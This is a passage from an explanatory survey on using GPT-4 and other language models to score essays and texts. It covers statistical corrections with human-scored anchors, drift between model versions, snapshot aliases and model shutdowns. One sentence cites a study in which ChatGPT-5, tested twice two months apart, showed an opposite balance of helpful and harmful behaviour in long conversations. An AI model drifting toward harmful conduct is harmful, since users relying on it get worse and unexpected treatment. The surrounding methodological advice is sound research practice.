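*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a similar two-step method. A regression first combines the scores for separate criteria, including their squares and products, into one number. Equipercentile mapping then converts this number to the human scale, which restores the spread that the regression removed. Both steps use only the anchor texts. With many criteria, the regression has many coefficients, so such methods need more anchors than an offset does.

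### When the ratings are data for a further analysis

Researchers often need an average, or a comparison between groups, rather than a score for each text. Treating GPT-4's ratings as human scores is risky here, because a large number of texts makes a biased result look precise. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated an analysis based on labels that were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

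Suppose GPT-4 rates 10,000 texts and their average is 3.60. People score a random 200 of them, and GPT-4's ratings of those 200 are 0.25 points too high on average. The corrected average is 3.60 − 0.25 = 3.35. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the 95% interval for such an estimate as

corrected average ± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences/n + variance of the model's ratings/N),

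where the differences are between the model's ratings and the human scores, n is the number of human-scored texts and N is the number of other texts. With the standard deviations and correlation from the earlier example, the variance of the differences is 0.68 and that of GPT-4's ratings is 0.64. The first term is 0.68/200 = 0.0034 and the second is about 0.64/10,000 = 0.00006, so about 98% of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human-scored texts.

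| Basis of the estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's 10,000 ratings, uncorrected | 3.60 ± 0.02 |
| The 200 human scores alone | Their average ± 0.14 |
| Both, with the correction | 3.35 ± 0.12 |

About 290 human scores alone would have given the same precision as the combination, so the 10,000 ratings helped as much as about 90 extra human scores. Having GPT-4 rate a million texts would hardly narrow the interval. To halve it, the researcher would need roughly four times as many human scores, or a model whose errors vary much less.

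A poor model can even make the corrected interval wider than the one from human scores alone. In this example, that would happen if GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human scores at less than about 0.4. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the ratings a weight, λ:

estimate = human average on the sample + λ × (model average on all texts − model average on the sample)

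A λ of 1 gives the ordinary correction, and a λ of 0 uses only the human scores. The method calculates this weight from the data, and with large samples the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the human scores alone.

A comparison between groups needs more than one overall correction. Suppose a researcher compares essays by students who had a tutor with essays by students who didn't, and GPT-4 overrates only the first group, by 0.25 points. The ratings will then show a benefit of tutoring even if there is none. Egami and colleagues developed design-based supervised learning for analyses of this kind. It replaces each rating with

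g + (R/π) × (h − g),

where g is the score predicted from the model's rating and any other useful information, h is the human score, R is 1 if a person scored the text and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for human scoring.

In the simplest case, g is GPT-4's rating. With 200 of 10,000 texts chosen at random, π is 0.02. A text that GPT-4 rated 4 and a person scored 3 gets the value 4 + (3 − 4)/0.02 = −46, while a text without a human score keeps its rating. Each human-scored text represents 50 texts, so its correction counts 50 times, and the resulting value isn't meaningful as a grade. Over all 10,000 texts, the corrections again lower the average by 0.25, to 3.35. The researcher can then compare the groups with an ordinary regression on the new values, which also correct for any error specific to one group.

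If g comes from a model fitted to the human scores, each text's score must be predicted by a model fitted only to the human scores of other texts. Egami and colleagues therefore split the texts into five parts and predict the scores in each part with a model fitted to the other four.

In one of their tests, the language model Flan-UL2 classified texts as misinformation or not with 77.6% accuracy. Its estimate of the share of misinformation was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% intervals almost never contained the true share. After the correction with 100 human labels, the intervals contained the true share 96% of the time. The typical error was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a set of texts about hate speech, where the model was only 36% accurate, the corrected estimate still had reliable intervals but was barely more precise than the one from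 human labels alone.

Design-based supervised learning requires the researcher to have all the texts at the start and to know the probability that each one will be chosen for human scoring. The researcher can sample some kinds of text more heavily if these probabilities are known, but picking the texts that look most interesting would break the requirement. The method also assumes that the human scores are correct, so if the human raters favor one group of writers, the corrected comparison will be biased toward that group too.

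## Keeping ratings comparable when the model changes

A correction fitted to one version of a model may be wrong for the next, which can be more lenient or severe, or rank the texts differently. Users don't always decide when the version changes, and may not notice that it has.

### Snapshots and names that can change

A request to OpenAI's service can name either a fixed snapshot, such as "gpt-4-0613", or an alias, such as "gpt-4". When OpenAI points an alias at a new snapshot, the researcher's program runs without an error, but the scores come from a different model.

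Suppose a researcher comparing two schools has GPT-4 rate one school's essays in May and the other's in July. If the alias switches to a new version in June that scores essays 0.3 points lower, the second school will seem 0.3 points worse than it is. Rating all the essays in random order would have spread the change evenly over both schools. Using a snapshot avoids the version change, although the provider may still alter the hardware and software that run the model.

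An alias may explain why GPT-4's ratings in the Passau study shifted in July 2023. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a later case in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In the second test, its long conversations showed the opposite balance between helpful and harmful behavior.

Aliases also cause confusion when OpenAI is about to shut down a model. Its email about the 2026 shutdowns listed the alias gpt-4-turbo but not the snapshot behind it. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer complained that users could only assume OpenAI would shut down the snapshot too.

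### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 on several tasks. None of the tasks involved rating texts, but some of the changes it found could have affected a rating study.

| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
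| Opinion survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Programs that passed the tests exactly as GPT-4 wrote them | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of text that wasn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Replies that followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Correct answers on a US medical exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The paper first became famous for a more dramatic result, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 2%, which Confino (2023) reported in the news article *Over just a few months...*. These figures came from the paper's original version, which tested only prime numbers. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critique of that version, tested both snapshots on 500 non-prime numbers. It concluded that both were guessing, because the March snapshot nearly always labeled numbers as prime and the June snapshot nearly always labeled them as not prime.

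The figures in the table come from the revised paper, which added 500 non-prime numbers. The March snapshot can't have given the same answer every time, because that would have scored 50%. About three quarters of the non-primes in this range are divisible by 2 or 3, and the March snapshot probably got many of these easy cases right. The critique had left them out by excluding numbers with a factor below 30.

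The critique's other objection was that the original paper counted formatting as failure. The June snapshot enclosed its programs in marks that display them neatly on a web page but stop them from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June snapshot did better than the March one. The result for square brackets is similar, because the June snapshot still used the brackets but capitalized the answer inside them.

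The critique argues that only the model's behavior, meaning what it does with a given prompt, had demonstrably changed, not its capability. This is convincing for the programs, but a rating study depends on behavior. On the prime-number questions, the prompt asked GPT-4 to think step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. A version that skips its reasoning there might also skip the comments that a rating prompt requests before the score. A change in format could also break the code that extracts the scores, but this would be easy to fix if the researcher had kept the full replies.

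Switching model snapshots can change many individual answers even when average accuracy changes little. On the medical exam, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed, so some errors disappeared while new ones appeared. Some of these changes can be random variation between runs. When Chen and colleagues repeated the opinion survey with the same GPT-3.5 snapshot, 2.8% or 7.0% of the answers changed, depending on the snapshot, compared with 27% when they switched snapshots.

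### Version changes in the essay audit

Sunkavalli's audit directly measured how new model versions changed essay scores, although not for GPT-4. All five version changes shifted scoring severity on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score (scale of 0 to 1,000) | 90% interval for the change in QWK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
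| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

The direction of the change in severity is unpredictable even within one model family, as Claude Sonnet first became more lenient and then much more severe. QWK clearly changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay about the same while severity changed. Tracking QWK would therefore reveal some version changes, but it requires human scores and doesn't show how far the average score has moved.

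All the models ran on Amazon's servers, so part of a shift in scores could come from changes in how Amazon ran them. Sunkavalli also lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and the English essays, after the provider classed the model as legacy. The loss showed up quickly because the audit regularly sent every model the same 12 test essays, and all 12 requests to Sonnet 4 failed. Sunkavalli kept Sonnet 4's scores for the Portuguese essays but had none for the English ones.

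A shift of 133 points would invalidate a comparison between years. If a school scored last year's essays with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with 4.6, and the students were equally good, the average would fall by 133 points, or 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores. If scores are roughly normal, an average student this year would seem to be at about the 23rd percentile of last year's class. Even if the students had improved by 40 points, the school would see a decline of 93.

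Scoring one set of anchor essays with both versions solves most of this problem. The corrected change between years is

(this year's average − new version's anchor average) − (last year's average − old version's anchor average).

If the old version gives last year's class 560 and the anchors 540, and the new version gives this year's class 427 and the anchors 407, both classes score 20 above the anchors, so the corrected change is 20 − 20 = 0. The formula doesn't use human scores, so the anchors need them only if the school also wants scores on the human scale. It assumes that the version change affects the anchors and the students' essays equally.

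When Sunkavalli calibrated each version with 100 essays, the false decline shrank from 133 points to an average of 0.1. The remaining error in a single calibration had a standard deviation of 6.6 points. This is much less than the 16-point uncertainty in a single model's offset from human scores, presumably because both versions scored the same anchor essays, so the noise in the human scores canceled out.

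### Testing a new version

The same anchors can show whether the version matters before anyone uses it. The user subtracts the old version's score from the new version's score for each anchor text, then applies a paired t-test:

t = average difference / (s/√m),

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and m is the number of texts. A value beyond about ±2 indicates a shift.

With 20 essays, each scored three times by both versions, this test had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five shifts in Sunkavalli's audit. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point shift between the Opus versions, required about 100 essays. Even if s is 47 points, the smallest value in the audit, the formula gives an expected t of only about 1.8 for a 19-point shift with 20 essays, compared with 4.0 with 100.

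The number of anchor texts needed depends on the smallest shift in ratings that would matter to the user. Detecting a shift of δ with 80% probability takes roughly 8 × (s/δ)² texts, where s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' ratings of the same texts. On a five-point scale with s at 0.6, detecting a shift of 0.2 points would take about 72 texts. If a smaller test finds no shift, that is weak evidence that the versions agree. For example, with 20 essays and s at 47 points, the 95% confidence interval extends 22 points on either side of the estimate.

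Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Li (2026) found in *Who Drifted* that companies' practice of repeating such a test every time a new score arrives raised a false alarm in 75% of the series where nothing had changed. Li proposes a statistical method that remains valid however often the user checks the scores. For a few planned tests, it is simpler to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

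Li also uses anchor texts to find out whether a fall in the average score of new essays comes from the essays or the model. Because the anchor texts stay the same, a change in their scores beyond ordinary noise suggests that the model has changed.

The t-test detects only a change in the average. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a much worse failure when open-weight models rated machine-learning research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which subtracting a constant would not have fixed. If a committee had funded the top 30%, switching from version 3.1 to 3.2 would have changed 59% of its choices. Reading the model's comments would not have revealed the problem, because version 3.2 still wrote comments specific to each proposal.

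Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 anchor ratings and three checks. If the new version gives nearly everything the same score, the user should not adopt it. If it reorders the texts more than repeated runs of one version do, the user should rescore the old texts with it. If only the average has changed, calibration is enough.

The anchors also have to resemble the real texts. On 48 anchor proposals, some chosen because they were clearly sound or flawed, Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations more severe than Gemma 3. On 220 other proposals, the difference was 0.11 and could have been due to chance.

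### The end of GPT-4

OpenAI announced on April 22, 2026 that it would shut down the last snapshot of the original GPT-4. The table lists the dates for the models used in these studies.

| Models | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 and the GPT-4 Turbo previews | March 26, 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613, GPT-4 Turbo and the first GPT-4o snapshot | October 23, 2026 |
| The remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, including GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini | January 14, 2027 |

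These dates apply to the service that researchers' programs use. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT earlier, on February 13, 2026, after announcing the change in January (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI announced the January 2027 shutdown on October 14, only three months ahead, although it promises on the same page to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. A study that follows students for a school year can outlast either notice period. OpenAI advises users to compare both models on representative requests before switching. A paired test needs the old model's scores, so anyone who still relies on GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 should have it score the anchor set before January 14.

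After a GPT-4 model is shut down, researchers can still reanalyze its published ratings by calculating a different statistic, trying another calibration or collecting new human scores for the same texts. But they can't test another prompt or add texts, and they can't measure run-to-run noise if the original study ran each request only once. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few researchers are likely to have that option.

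In the 2023 dispute over prime numbers, critics could send 500 new numbers to both snapshots and discover a flaw in the test. With those snapshots gone, they could now study only the replies that Chen and colleagues released. Repeating an old study with a newer model is still worthwhile, but a different result would not show that the original was wrong, because the change of model could explain it.

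### What a study should save

| Material | Later use |
|---|---|
| The texts, or their identifiers if the researcher can't share them | New ratings of the same texts |
| Each human rater's scores, kept separate | Agreement among the people |
| The full prompt, including rubric and examples | The same request to another model |
| Snapshot, date and settings of every request | Matching each score to a model version |
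| Every complete reply, including invalid ones | Checking how the researcher extracted the scores |
| Scores from every run, with token probabilities if available | Estimating noise and recalculating averages |
| The anchor texts and their scores | Comparison with later models |

Even large studies can save every reply. Sunkavalli saved all 110,571. The rules of the ASAP competition forbid redistributing its essays, so Sunkavalli released the scores with the official essay numbers and a program that other researchers can use to check whether they have the right file.

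### Open-weight models as an alternative

A researcher who downloads an open-weight model can keep using it after the developer stops offering it. A revision hash, a code that identifies one exact version of the files, lets others confirm that they have the same model. Zhang and Yang used revision hashes to fix the versions of Mistral, Gemma and Qwen they compared, so the changes they found in those models can't come from a provider replacing the model without notice. Old and new versions also both remain available, so a researcher can add anchors later.

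Using an open model instead of a closed one may reduce rating quality only slightly. In Sunkavalli's audit, the correlations with human scores on the Portuguese essays were 0.49 to 0.53 for the open Llama and Qwen models and 0.47 to 0.56 for the closed models. Rangel and Davalos found a larger apparent gap on American school essays, where two Claude models did best, but they ran those two models on only 50 essays.

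The main drawback is the computing power needed to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its parameters alone, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Compressing the model reduces this but can change its scores, so the researcher has to save the compressed version too. Someone also has to install and maintain the software, and record its version and the hardware, because both can affect the output.

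Researchers can avoid most of this work by paying a company to run an open-weight model. Sunkavalli did this, and requests cost an average of about 0.4 cents across all the models in the audit. The company controls the hardware, the software and possibly the model version, as with a closed model. But if it stops offering the model, researchers can run the same weights elsewhere.
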